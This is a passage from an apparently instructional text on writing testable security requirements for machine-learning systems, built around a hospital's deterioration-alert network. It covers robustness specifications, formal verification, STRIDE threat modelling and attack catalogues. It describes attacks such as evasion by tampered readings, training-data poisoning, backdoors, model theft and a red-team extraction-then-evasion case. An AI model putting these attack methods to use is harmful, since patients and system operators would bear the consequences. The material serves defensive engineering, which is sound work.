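| How often? | For at least 90 per cent of patients who deteriorate |
| Which version does the tester examine? | The one in use, after any quantizing |

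Let A(x) be the set of series that the attacker could make from a patient's true series x. The requirement is then

Pₓ [ alert(x′) for every x′ in A(x) ] ≥ 0.9

where x comes from a randomly chosen patient who is deteriorating. The probability is over patients, and the attacker may choose the worst x′ for each one. Because A(x) includes x itself, a deterioration that the network misses without any tampering also counts as a failure.

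The tester takes 500 such patients whose records were not used in training. For each, an attack program searches for a tampered series that produces no alert. If it finds none, a second program, the verifier described below, tries to prove that none exists. Suppose the search succeeds for 25 patients, the verifier finds a proof for 455, and 20 remain undecided. The network then resists tampering for 91 to 95 per cent of the sample. The hospital should count the undecided cases as failures, because otherwise a weak search would improve the score.

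Even 91 per cent is not quite enough, because the 500 patients are only a sample. To be 95 per cent confident that the true share is at least 90 per cent, the hospital needs proofs for 462 of the 500. It could give the verifier more time, improve the network or test more patients.

The condition about what a body can produce is harder to write down. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how a specification can include a second network that has learned what realistic changes look like. The hospital could train such a network on readings from people before and after exercise. The guarantee would then depend on that network's accuracy, which becomes one of the assumptions in W.

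### What random trials can show

A cheaper test would shift each patient's readings at random, within 5 per cent, and check for an alert. Suppose a tester does this 299 times, with a new random patient and new random shifts each time, and the alert never fails. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent or more, the probability of such a clean run would be at most

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

This is just under 5 per cent, so the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. With 298 trials the figure would be slightly over 5 per cent. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n.

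That rate applies to random shifts. Suppose the network misses a deterioration only if ten particular readings all fall by more than 4 per cent. If each reading shifts at random by between −5 and +5 per cent, any one of them will fall that far one time in ten, and all ten will do so one time in ten billion. Even 299 million random trials would probably not find the fault. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate which readings matter and lower all ten.

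This can happen to very accurate networks too. Gilmer and colleagues report that, on an artificial data set, an attacker could reliably find errors even when the network got fewer than one in 100 million random cases wrong. The 299 trials are good evidence about sensor noise, and the hospital may want a separate requirement for that.

### Whether a security requirement may be a probability

In O'Reilly's *Security requirements*, an online extract from the textbook *Software Engineering*, Ian Sommerville writes, "You cannot specify safety or security requirements as probabilities." He explains that such requirements often state what the system shall not do. He also stresses that attacks are deliberate, which suggests a good reason for the rule. An attacker can keep trying, and an attack that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent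 attempts.

Classical security already depends on probabilities. Someone who steals a bank card and gets three tries at a random four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing correctly. The bank can accept this because it chooses the PIN at random and limits the number of tries. Differential privacy is similar, since the training algorithm supplies the randomness.

So a probability is acceptable when it covers something the attacker does not control. The requirement about tampered readings meets this condition because nobody chooses which patients deteriorate. A limit based on the 299 random trials fails it because the attacker chooses the shifts.

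In safety engineering, *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) sets bounds on how uncertain a car's perception may be in each driving situation, so that the risk of a crash stays reasonable. This works for natural conditions such as rain, but it may not be enough for security, because an attacker might look for the situation in which the car performs worst.

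Attackers can also choose when to try, and can try more than once. The hospital required that small shifts cause a false alarm for no more than one stable patient in 100, but a patient who wants a bed can try every day. If each daily attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the patient would have a 26 per cent chance of succeeding within 30 days. The hospital should therefore limit the number of successes per attacker per month, and test on whole months of readings.

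Sommerville's rule still suits anything that ordinary code can enforce. For example, "The server shall reject readings from unregistered devices" should have no percentage in it. If the hospital applied the rule to learned behaviour, it would end up with either a requirement that no known network could meet or no requirement at all.

### Accuracy and cost

Making a network more robust can make it worse for everyone else. Suppose the ordinary network misses 4 per cent of deteriorations without tampering and 60 per cent with it, and a hardened network misses 6 and 15 per cent. If tampering affects a share q of the cases, the two networks miss equally many when

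4(1 − q) + 60q = 6(1 − q) + 15q

which gives q ≈ 0.043. Below about 4 per cent tampering, the hardened network misses more deteriorations overall. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of this kind for real image classifiers. One defence was worth having only if attackers using a particular method were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time, and another was never the best choice.

Few patients are likely to hide their own deterioration, so on these numbers the hospital should keep the ordinary network and use other controls, such as having a nurse repeat suspicious measurements. But the calculation assumes that q stays the same, and a trick that works may spread. It also treats all missed cases as equally harmful. The hospital should therefore state the ordinary and robust accuracy requirements together and specify which takes priority if no network meets both.

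Testing also costs money. A verifier that takes 100 seconds per patient needs about 14 hours for 500 patients, and the hospital has to repeat this each time it retrains the network.

### What formal verification can express and prove

A verifier receives a network, a set of permitted inputs and a forbidden output. It returns a permitted input that produces the forbidden output, proves that there is none, or gives up. For a patient whose first heart-rate reading is 80, the hospital would ask for numbers that satisfy both of these conditions:

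- 76 ≤ X₁ ≤ 84, with a similar 5 per cent range for each of the other 863 readings
- Y < 0.5, where Y is the network's output and the system raises an alert at 0.5 or above

Any solution is a successful attack. If the verifier proves that none exists, no tampering within these ranges can suppress this patient's alert.

Most verifiers accept such questions in a common language called VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 allowed only one network with one input and one output, and did not formally define what a question meant. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) supplies that definition and allows several networks in one question. With two copies of its network, the hospital could ask whether a lower blood-oxygen reading can ever reduce the predicted risk when everything else stays the same. It could also ask whether any input in a given range triggers an alert in the original network but not in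 the quantized one, or the reverse.

Many verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but computers round, so a proof may not hold for the network in use. VNN-LIB 2.0 requires whoever writes the query to permit this simplification explicitly.

The language still consists of comparisons and arithmetic, so nobody can use it to define a deterioration. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) notes that researchers have used verification mainly for a few properties, above all local robustness. But researchers have begun to make specifications more useful to other professions. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, states its properties in ordinary clinical units instead of the rescaled numbers that the network receives. Engineers supply each patient's details separately, so one specification serves all patients.

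A yes-or-no verdict may also be too coarse. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) presents a method that lets the analyst group outputs by how serious a mistake would be. For example, a car that mistakes a "yield" sign for a "stop" sign will still slow down. If the hospital's network sorted patients into "urgent", "see today" and "stable", the hospital could accept that tampering sometimes turns "urgent" into "see today" but require a proof that it never turns "urgent" into "stable".

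Size is the main obstacle. The general problem is NP-complete, and Marzari and colleagues explain that the number of cases a verifier must examine can grow exponentially. An annual competition gives an idea of what researchers attempt. This year it included 3,618 questions about 553 networks, and 13 tools took part (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

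The largest network had 138 million weights, but some questions about it involved changing only a single pixel, while others let all 150,528 input values change. The competition also included two vision transformers, a type of network related to those behind language models, with only about 70,000 weights each. For these, the permitted change was one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Each tool had 100 seconds per picture.

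Verifiers can be wrong too. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one. One entrant describes its tool's proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". A hospital that relies on a proof has to add the verifier's correctness to W.

The competition problem most like the hospital's comes from the aerospace company Collins. Its networks estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from a series of sensor readings. They have between 60,000 and 262,000 weights and receive 400 to 800 numbers. In the robustness questions, between 2 and 16 of those numbers vary, by 5 to 40 per cent, while in the hospital's question all 864 vary. If the hospital wants proofs for most of its patients, it may have to choose a small network that suits the verifier, which is a reason to settle this requirement before anyone designs the network.

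## Finding requirements with a data flow diagram and STRIDE

The hospital can test a requirement only if somebody has thought to write it. Misuse cases and anti-goals both depend on what the analyst knows or records. In threat modelling, the analyst describes a system and works through it systematically to list what attackers could do. This at least provides a fixed set of places to look. The best-known method combines a data flow diagram, which shows how data moves through a system, with the six STRIDE categories.

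STRIDE comes from Microsoft, where Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder wrote the company's first documented threat modelling method in 1999. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008) recalls that early sessions relied on brainstorming, and that even experts struggled to get complete or repeatable results. The advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many engineers, which Shostack compares to asking security experts to think like a professional chef.

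### The procedure

The analyst draws the system using four kinds of element. An external entity is a person or system outside the team's control, a process is running code, a data store holds data at rest, and a data flow carries data between the other elements. In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues give rules for spotting a faulty diagram. Data cannot appear from nowhere or vanish, so every store needs a writer and a reader. In their example, a company collects sales figures in a database, and the first diagram shows nobody reading them. The customer had not mentioned the readers, but the security analysis has to include them.

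Next, the analyst marks trust boundaries, the lines that separate parts of the system with different privileges. Hernan and colleagues call these perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. Trust depends on the task, and in their example, people may trust a dentist with their teeth but probably not with their spark plugs.

The analyst then takes each element in turn and considers the categories that apply to its type.

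| Category | What the attacker does | Property at stake | External entity | Process | Data store | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as someone or something else | Authentication | Yes | Yes | | |
| Tampering | Changes data or code | Integrity | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repudiation | Denies having done something | Non-repudiation | Yes | Yes | Disputed | |
| Information disclosure | Gets or passes on data without permission | Confidentiality | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
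| Denial of service | Uses up or blocks a resource | Availability | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers they should not have | Authorisation | | Yes | | |

Only two STRIDE categories apply to an external entity because the team does not control it. A doctor is not part of the system the hospital designs, but the hospital can check who is logging on and record what they do. Hernan and colleagues do not apply repudiation to data stores, while Shostack applies it to stores that hold logs. The table came from an unpublished analysis of earlier security faults, and Shostack does not claim that it suits every organisation.

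An analyst can use a ready-made attack tree to get from "tampering with a data flow" to a particular threat. *Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems* (Jaal, 2024) takes such trees from a 2006 book on secure development. Although the trees were drawn up for ordinary software, they can also help an analyst find attacks on learning. For example, one branch covers replay, in which an attacker resends a genuine message. A replayed bank transfer might be paid twice, and Jaal points out that replayed training data may cause the model to give too much weight to the repeated patterns.

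The last step is to turn each threat into a requirement. *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture* (Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) does this for several ways of training and running a model. It concludes that systems must verify the integrity of data and models during every exchange, which a tester could check by altering a file in transit. It also recommends limiting the number of parties involved in training, but a tester would need a specific limit to check against.

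Dealing with every threat on the list does not prove that the system is secure. Hernan and colleagues warn that components that each resist spoofing may not resist it when combined, because joining systems often breaks the assumptions they were built on.

### The first attempt to cover learned models as well

Wilhjelm and Younis (2020) wrote in *A Threat Analysis Methodology for Security Requirements Elicitation in Machine Learning* that no systematic process for eliciting requirements covered both attacks on learned models and traditional threats. They appear to have been the first to try to build one. On an example system, they used STRIDE and a data flow diagram to list threats, then used Microsoft's "bug bar" to rank them and Microsoft's library of attacks to find mitigations. They divided the model into input, processing and output and looked for attacks on each, according to *STRIDE-AI*,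 which presents a later method that starts from the ways an asset can fail.

A bug bar is a guide to how serious each kind of fault is. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote Microsoft's version for AI. In a companion guide, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall and colleagues give the mitigations, severity and nearest traditional equivalent of each attack. They rate evasion that produces a wrong answer the attacker chose as critical and compare it to elevation of privilege, because the attacker controls the model. They rate evasion that produces an arbitrary wrong answer as only "important" and compare it to a temporary denial of service.

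These comparisons do not fit the STRIDE table well. The table does not list elevation of privilege as a threat to data flows, so an analyst who followed the comparison would look for evasion at the process that runs the model. Other analysts classify evasion as tampering with the flow of queries. The difference matters little as long as somebody records the threat, and Hernan and colleagues advise readers not to get "too hung up over the terminology".

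A threat ranking made for one company can mislead another organization. Marshall and colleagues treat membership inference as a privacy issue and leave the response to privacy staff, so a hospital that kept only threats with a security rating would drop it. Microsoft's current scheme rates membership inference as moderate if the training data is confidential. It reserves its top rating for evasion that lets an attacker steal another user's data or act in their name without any action by that user. Evasion that hides a patient's deterioration does neither, so the hospital would have to rank that threat by the harm to the patient.

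Wilhjelm and Younis hoped that their method would help team members who know only their own field. Marchal and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that general threat modelling has little practical value without experienced security experts, and that even those experts are still largely unfamiliar with attacks on learned models. STRIDE can prompt an analyst to ask how someone might tamper with a query, but an analyst who has never heard of evasion may think only of corrupted messages. The attack library is supposed to give analysts the knowledge of such attacks that they lack.

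The 2020 study did not achieve the combination it called for. Jaal and Bahsi note that it listed only adversarial threats, their term for attacks on models, learning algorithms or training data. Its diagram also left out most of the data preparation and training because it showed a model from a third party.

### The hospital's diagram

Jaal and Bahsi use a single data flow diagram to look for both classical and learning-specific threats. Its two external entities are the patient and the doctor, who represents all medical staff. Six of its ten processes collect and relay readings: three sensors, their controller, the phone app and the central server. The other four are data engineering (which includes labelling), training, tuning and performance monitoring. The two data stores are the central database and the model registry, and 25 data flows connect these elements.

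The central server and its database link six areas, each with its own trust boundary.

| Boundary | Elements inside | Flows inside that the analysis trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Three sensors; controller | Readings and settings |
| Patient | Patient; phone app | Logging on to the app |
| Doctor | Doctor | None |
| Data processing | Data engineering | None |
| Model development | Training; tuning | The trained model |
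| Model operation | Model registry; performance monitoring | Test queries and the predictions they return |

Jaal and Bahsi analyse the learning-related part of the system, which contains four processes, the registry and nine flows. Three of the flows stay inside a boundary. The other six cross one and carry raw data, training data, reference data for monitoring, the finished model, queries and predictions.

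They found 18 threats, of which eight are adversarial and ten conventional. The paper prints a selection, and Jaal's thesis gives the full list.

| Element type | Adversarial threats | Conventional threats |
|---|---|---|
| Data flows (10) | Poisoning the training data; evasion through queries; model extraction, membership inference and data reconstruction through predictions | Disclosure of raw, training or reference data; unreliable raw data; replacing the model on its way to the registry; stealing it there; flooding the model with queries |
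| Data store (3) | Altering the model in the registry | Replacing the model; stealing it |
| Processes (5) | Poisoning during data engineering; altering the model during training or tuning | Disclosure from data engineering, monitoring or the central server; unreliable records from the central server; stealing the model during training or tuning |

The same threat can appear at several elements, so the list contains only 11 different threats. The repetition is useful because the hospital may need a different requirement at each element. For example, an attacker could use a stolen password to steal the model from the registry, but would have to intercept network traffic to steal it on its way there.

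The list is much shorter than the STRIDE table would allow. Six flows with three categories each, one store with four (Jaal counts repudiation) and five processes with six, including the central server, give

6 × 3 + 1 × 4 + 5 × 6 = 52

combinations of element and category. The 18 threats cover 21 of these. Every one of them is a form of tampering, information disclosure or denial of service, so spoofing, repudiation and elevation of privilege do not appear as threats in their own right. Jaal discusses all three in the text, mainly as ways to carry out or conceal other attacks, and considers them too general to count as specific to AI.

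Some of the gaps in the list are harmless. Jaal reasons that an interruption to the flow of training data matters little because the hospital rarely uses it. But the list also leaves out tampering with a prediction on its way back to the server, where an attacker could change "deteriorating" to "stable" without fooling the model. Jaal writes that this could have severe consequences but is not directly related to the model. A hospital that took its requirements from the list alone would miss this threat.

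### From threat to requirement

Jaal and Bahsi identify threats but leave countermeasures to future work, so the requirements in the next table are illustrations that do not come from their paper. The numbers in the requirements are placeholders. The table covers one data flow, one data store and one process, and lists every STRIDE category that applies to each.

| Element | Category | Threat | Requirement |
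|---|---|---|---|
| Query flow | Tampering | Someone on the network alters a patient's readings so that the model misses a deterioration | The model shall not process a query that differs from what the server sent |
| | Information disclosure | Someone on the network collects queries | Nobody who records the traffic shall be able to read the queries in it |
| | Denial of service | Someone floods the model with queries | The model shall answer the server within two seconds while another machine sends 10,000 requests a minute |
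| Model registry | Tampering | Someone replaces or alters the approved model | The registry shall not release a model without the clinical team's approval |
| | Repudiation | A contractor releases a model and denies it | A log that no registry account can change shall show who released each model |
| | Information disclosure | Someone copies the weights | Only the registry and the prediction server shall be able to read the weights |
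| | Denial of service | Someone deletes the models | Staff shall be able to restore the last approved model within an hour |
| Data engineering | Spoofing | An attacker's program poses as this process to receive patients' records or send false training data | The server and the training process shall exchange data only with a program that proves its identity |
| | Tampering | A labeller enters false labels | If one labeller mislabels 2,000 histories, the retrained model shall still catch 95 per cent of deteriorations |
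| | Repudiation | A labeller denies having changed a label | The labelling tool shall record who set or changed each label, and when |
| | Information disclosure | Malware copies the records | The process shall be able to send data only to training and monitoring |
| | Denial of service | Someone stops the process | None, because retraining can wait for a few days |
| | Elevation of privilege | A labeller gains access to other labellers' work | A labeller's account shall not be able to change labels on histories assigned to someone else |

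Only the requirement about 2,000 mislabelled histories is learning-specific. It depends on the classical requirement in the last row, because a labeller who could change everyone's labels could mislabel far more than 2,000. An analyst who considered only attacks on learning would probably not have written the classical requirement.

The first row covers evasion by the attacker whom Jaal describes, who intercepts the query and makes small changes to it, but not by the patient who walks about before a measurement. The hospital therefore still needs its earlier requirement about shifts of up to 5 per cent. An analyst could easily overlook this patient, because the diagram represents evasion as tampering with a message. The thesis states that AI-specific attacks need some conventional attack beforehand, which is not true here. The later paper claims this only for various situations.

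The row without a requirement gives a reason, which would no longer hold if the hospital began to retrain its model every hour.

### How the drawing affects the result

The STRIDE categories an analyst considers depend on which data flow diagram symbol they use to represent the model. Jaal and Bahsi found no agreement in earlier work on which symbol to use.

| The model as | Categories | Threats that an analyst may miss |
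|---|---|---|
| An external entity | Spoofing; repudiation | Replacing, altering, stealing or overloading the model |
| A data store | Tampering; repudiation; information disclosure; denial of service | A program that poses as the model; a model file that runs malicious code |
| A process | All six | None by category, but a single symbol hides the difference between the stored file and the program that runs it |

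A 2018 threat model of mobile health systems drew the machine learning model as an external entity, and a 2022 study of intrusion detection did the same for the deployed model. This excludes tampering and information disclosure from the analysis of the model. The analyst could still find evasion or extraction on the flows to and from the model, but would have no reason to consider what happens to the model itself. The choice would make more sense for a model run by a cloud provider, because a hospital using it could not protect the provider's files, though it would still have to find out whether the provider protected them.

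Wilhjelm and Younis drew the model as a process. Jaal and Bahsi object that this does not separate the stored model from the application software. They drew it as a data store instead, because a registry, like a database, responds to requests and does not usually start connections. But in their diagram the registry also makes the predictions, which requires running code.

The hospital could avoid the problem by drawing the registry as a store and the prediction server as a process that loads models from it. The analyst would then consider four categories for the registry, six for the server and three for the flow between them, or 13 combinations instead of four. Elevation of privilege at the server should lead to the requirement that loading a model shall not execute code from the file, and spoofing to the requirement that the central server shall accept predictions only from the genuine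 prediction server.

Trust boundaries have a similar effect. Jaal and Bahsi do not look for threats to a flow that stays inside a boundary, so they never examine the trained model on its way from training to tuning. They assume that organisational procedures protect it. Yet they distrust the flow of labelled data because different teams may handle its two ends, and they separate training from tuning because different teams may do each. By the same reasoning, the trained model should cross a boundary. Someone who replaced it at that point could get a backdoor into the finished model without invalidating any later signature.

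They also trust the readings that pass from the sensors to their controller. Jaal argues that such a network on the patient's body can be secure, and considers a stolen or infected phone unlikely. The hospital should record these as trust assumptions.

Hernan and colleagues discuss a flow of this kind, between a program and its database, in their sales example. Both ends are trusted, so they advise spending less effort on the flow but not ignoring it, because anything can fail and the database may turn out to be on another machine. Marshall and colleagues go further and tell analysts to assume that someone has compromised both the training data and its supplier. If the hospital followed this advice, it would put a boundary around the training data wherever it came from.

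The analyst also has to include the training data in the diagram. Marshall and colleagues ask reviewers whether a system trains on inputs from users. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog suggests that this amounts to asking whether the team has drawn a data flow diagram that includes its training data. A diagram of only the hospital's finished service would contain queries and predictions but no labels, so the analyst would have no element to check for poisoning.

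Beyer (2026), in *TRACE*, criticises the reliance on boundaries more generally, arguing that STRIDE deals with people who exceed their permissions but hardly with those who do harm within them. An example is a labeller who deliberately mislabels the histories assigned to them. Hernan and colleagues do warn that attackers may be insiders with legitimate access, so an experienced analyst can find this threat with STRIDE. Someone who only works through the table may miss it, because no category refers to abuse of a permission.

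### What four experts found missing

Jaal and Bahsi had no complete list of the system's threats to compare theirs with, so they asked four experts from their professional networks to review their list. The experts had more than five years of experience on average, in security, machine learning or both. Jaal gave them the diagram, the list of threats and 27 questions.

All four accepted using a data store for the registry, although one would have separated the model in use from older versions. Three wanted performance monitoring to begin earlier, during tuning. They also agreed that all 11 threats were relevant.

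When asked what was missing, one expert named privilege escalation, human error, rogue employees and physical attacks. A second also mentioned insiders, and a third mentioned backdoors. The fourth said a generative model would raise many other issues, but the hospital's system does not use one.

Jaal left these threats off the list because they were not specific enough to AI. This reason is weak, since ten of the 18 threats on the list are conventional. Jaal also seems to confuse two meanings of "backdoor". Jaal's list uses the word for a hidden way into a computer, which is conventional, but an attacker can also train a backdoor into a model, as Jaal mentions when discussing poisoned training data. The later paper concedes that privilege escalation and insiders deserve another look, and that backdoors could affect model development.

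The thesis concludes from the review that it has identified "all the relevant AI/ML-specific threats". The experts' answers do not support this, because judging each listed threat relevant does not show that the list is complete. The questionnaire included one open question about omissions, but the experts had read the list by then and had probably begun to think along the same lines. The hospital would learn more by asking its reviewers to list threats from the diagram themselves before seeing the team's list.

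## Finding requirements from assets, failures, hazards and attack catalogues

Reviewers who work from the hospital's diagram will mostly think of threats to the things drawn in it. To find others, the hospital's analysts can ask how each asset might fail, look up recorded attacks, work back from harm to patients, or study what goes wrong in a prototype.

### Assets and the ways they fail

Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out how a product could fail and what would follow. For their method STRIDE-AI, Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, combine it with the six STRIDE categories. The analysis has four steps:

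1. The people responsible for an asset list its functions, including what it must not do.
2. The team notes what each function needs from other assets.
3. The team looks for defects that could impair a function, with their causes and effects. These are the failure modes.
4. A security analyst matches each failure mode to the security property it damages, and so to a STRIDE threat.

Their main example is a system that predicts hardware failures at solar power plants. A data logger at each plant signs the sensor readings. The energy company's platform then adds labels and sends the training set to a separate platform, which trains the model. The entry for the labelled data is roughly as follows.

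| Question | Answer for the labelled data |
|---|---|
| What is it for? | It gives the learning algorithm examples with their right answers |
| How can it fail? | Someone deletes enough items, adds enough false ones or flips enough labels |
| Which properties does that damage? | Authenticity and integrity |
| Which threats follow? | Spoofing and tampering |
| How could someone tamper? | By adding items that never came from the plant, or by flipping the labels on genuine items |

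The loggers' signatures rule out the first kind of tampering but not the second, because the company adds the labels after the loggers have signed. The hospital's rule about signed readings leaves the same gap, so the hospital also needs a requirement that the training process shall reject any example whose label differs from the one in the labelling tool's record. A tester can check this by changing one label after it leaves the labelling tool.

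Going through assets one at a time also turns up some that are easy to overlook as targets. Many developers set aside validation data to decide when to stop training. Mauri and Damiani point out that altering a single item of this data may raise the measured error enough to end training early. They also treat the requirements as an asset, which can fail by, for example, understating how serious a leak would be.

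They also redefine the security properties for learned models. A training set is confidential if someone who observes the model learns no more about any record than if a random record had replaced it. Taken literally, this definition is close to differential privacy with ε = 0, and a network that met it could learn nothing from its data. The hospital's numerical limit on membership inference is more practical.

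The method comes with lists of which properties matter for each asset, but an analyst should not rely on them completely. The entry for raw data includes confidentiality, but the entry for labelled data does not. That may suit a solar plant, but the hospital's labels record which patients deteriorated. The entry for trained models also omits confidentiality, although the one for deployed models includes all six properties. A hospital that copied these entries could have no requirement to prevent theft of the model before its release. It would do better to consider all six properties for every asset and record a reason for each one it drops.

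### Catalogues of risks and attacks

A catalogue lets an analyst find attacks they have never heard of. The oldest of the three large catalogues is by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (2020), which analysed a generic machine learning system and listed 78 risks. Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems* noted that most earlier work had been about protecting systems already in operation, while this list was for people designing them.

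The institute's model has nine components. *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (McGraw, 2021) lists 13 risks for the first component, raw data, starting with data confidentiality. An analyst at the hospital could derive both the classical rule about who may read patients' records and the learning-specific limit on membership inference from this entry.

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning offers its list of 78 risks as a baseline and expects designers to analyse their own systems in detail. *BIML Results* reports that the institute has since adapted the list to large language models.

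MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. It lists tactics (an attacker's goal at a given stage), techniques (ways to achieve that goal), mitigations and case studies. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* explains that 14 of the 16 tactics come from MITRE's older database of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a substitute model to practise on.

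ATLAS is growing quickly. The table compares the figures in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) with those that CyberDefenders and EC-Council, a training company, give for the more recent version.

| Entries | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 101 |
| Techniques and sub-techniques together | 112 | 170 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 35 |
| Case studies | 33 | 57 |

The number of techniques in ATLAS rose by half in eight months, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes a new release every month. A hospital that takes requirements from ATLAS should therefore record which release it used. The hospital's list is not necessarily a third too short, because much of the recent work concerned language models and agents, not prediction networks like its own.

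One case study shows how to use an entry. In 2020 Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud computing resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, searched for inputs that the copy got wrong, and used them to make the real model approve resources it should have refused. An analyst at the hospital can go through the same steps and ask which requirement would stop each one. The limit on copying applies to the first step, and the evasion requirement applies to the last, where it has to hold against an attacker who has practised on a copy.

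Before a mitigation in ATLAS can become a requirement, somebody has to specify what evidence would show that a particular system has implemented it. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), which describes a way to turn ATLAS into rules that a computer can apply, calls the mitigations "technology agnostic abstractions".

The third catalogue is the *AI Exchange* (2026) of OWASP, an open community best known for its lists of weaknesses in web applications. The catalogue was 321 pages long in April and, besides general controls, testing and privacy, has chapters on input threats, development-time threats and conventional threats at runtime, so it covers both classical and learning-specific requirements. The hospital could look for theft of its network in all three threat chapters, since someone might copy the network through queries, steal it from the data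 team's computers or steal it from the prediction server.

OWASP also publishes a much shorter list of the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describes this year's edition as the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. The third risk on the list is excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools and permissions than it needs. A top ten helps a team decide where to start, but it is a poor source for a full set of requirements because it has to leave out other risks.

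### Fitting a catalogue to one system

A long catalogue does not tell an analyst which entries apply. ADMIn, short for "attacks on dataset, model and input", is a procedure for finding out. Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024), in *ADMIn*, start from a standard diagram of how developers build AI software, with ten processes from requirements engineering to monitoring, and a list of nine types of attack drawn from research. The analyst then:

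1. takes the standard diagram;
2. removes whatever the project does not use;
3. adds whatever is missing;
4. goes through the processes in order and marks the attacks that could apply to each;
5. relates the attacks to STRIDE, if anyone needs that.

They tried it with the developers of an app that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals from photographs. The software and its data were public, so there was nothing to steal. But an attacker who compromised the data repositories could poison the training pictures, which came from iNaturalist, a generally trusted site. Users could also submit altered photographs. To address the poisoning risk, an analyst might require that the developers be able to detect any change to the training pictures since their last review.

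The second case, software that finds potholes in pictures of roads, shows that the method depends on the people applying it. The developers dismissed flooding because only known clients could use the software, and interception because they trusted their cloud provider. Both reasons are assumptions about trust, and a client's stolen password would defeat the first. The results also exclude copying the model as a threat because the software is open source, yet they describe the training data as private. If the weights are public too, anyone can test whether a given picture was in the training set, but the only data theft the results include is theft of the whole data set.

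Step 2 also has a drawback. Neither project monitored its model after release, so the analysts deleted monitoring from both diagrams and then had no reason to ask whether the projects should have it.

Kumar and colleagues argue that starting from assets suits developers, but that organisations that only use AI software do better starting from attacks. They ran both trials with developers, so their evidence doesn't settle this. A hospital that bought its model might struggle to complete step 2 without the supplier's help.

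### Hazards

A hazard analysis starts from harm to people. The car industry uses hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) for malfunctions and threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) for attacks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the two for networks that interpret camera images in self-driving cars. It covers five limitations of these networks: failing in unfamiliar situations, needing a lot of computation, being hard to explain, giving implausible outputs such as pedestrians in mid-air, and being sensitive to altered inputs.

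The joint analysis has five stages:

1. Define the system. Here it takes camera pictures and passes a list of objects, or a labelled map of the scene, to the software that plans the car's route.
2. Work out how each limitation could make the system malfunction. For the security side, list the assets and set a goal for each.
3. Describe the hazards and the threats.
4. Rate them. A hazard's rating depends on its severity, on how often the situation arises (exposure) and on whether the driver could still prevent the harm (controllability). A threat's rating depends on its impact and its feasibility.
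5. Set safety goals, and decide for each threat whether to reduce the risk or accept it.

The results fill three tables. These are the entries for sensitivity to altered inputs.

| Table | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assets and security goals | The asset is the network's output and the property is integrity. The goal is to avoid errors caused by manipulated inputs. The threat is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network see an empty road |
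| Hazards | A crafted input causes a crash or a missed detection. Controllability gets the worst rating, because a highly automated car does not fall back on a driver. The safety goal is robustness against manipulated inputs |
| Threats | The impact of the sticker is high (a possible crash) and its feasibility is medium (the attacker has to get close), which makes the risk high. The treatment is physical robustness and adversarial training |

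A tester could not check either goal. The analyst still has to specify how large the sticker may be, and from what distance and how often the car must recognise the vehicle. The last table omits these details and lists adversarial training, which is a control.

The hospital should also assess controllability, which STRIDE analysts do not consider. If the network misses a deterioration, a relative may notice that the patient looks ill, but nobody will notice if the patient lives alone. The hospital could set a stricter limit on missed deteriorations for these patients or require a second alarm.

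Combining the safety and security analyses also shows where their results differ. Pavlitska and colleagues judge implausible outputs to be a relatively small safety risk, since a driver may be able to regain control, but a greater security risk, because an attacker can cause them deliberately.

The security half of the analysis has gaps, though. Pavlitska and colleagues name six assets but set aside three, including the training pipeline, because they say the network's limitations do not directly affect them. Yet the only threat whose feasibility they rate as high is an attacker uploading manipulated pictures to the training data, and the treatment, monitoring the integrity of the data set, applies to the pipeline. Because they did not analyse the pipeline as an asset, it has no security goal of its own, and nothing in the table would prompt an analyst to ask who is allowed to add pictures.

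There is no goal for confidentiality either; all the goals concern integrity, availability or non-repudiation. This omission is natural when the analysis starts from crashes, because a stolen model injures nobody by itself. But a thief can use the weights to design a more effective sticker, so the theft makes one of the listed hazards more likely.

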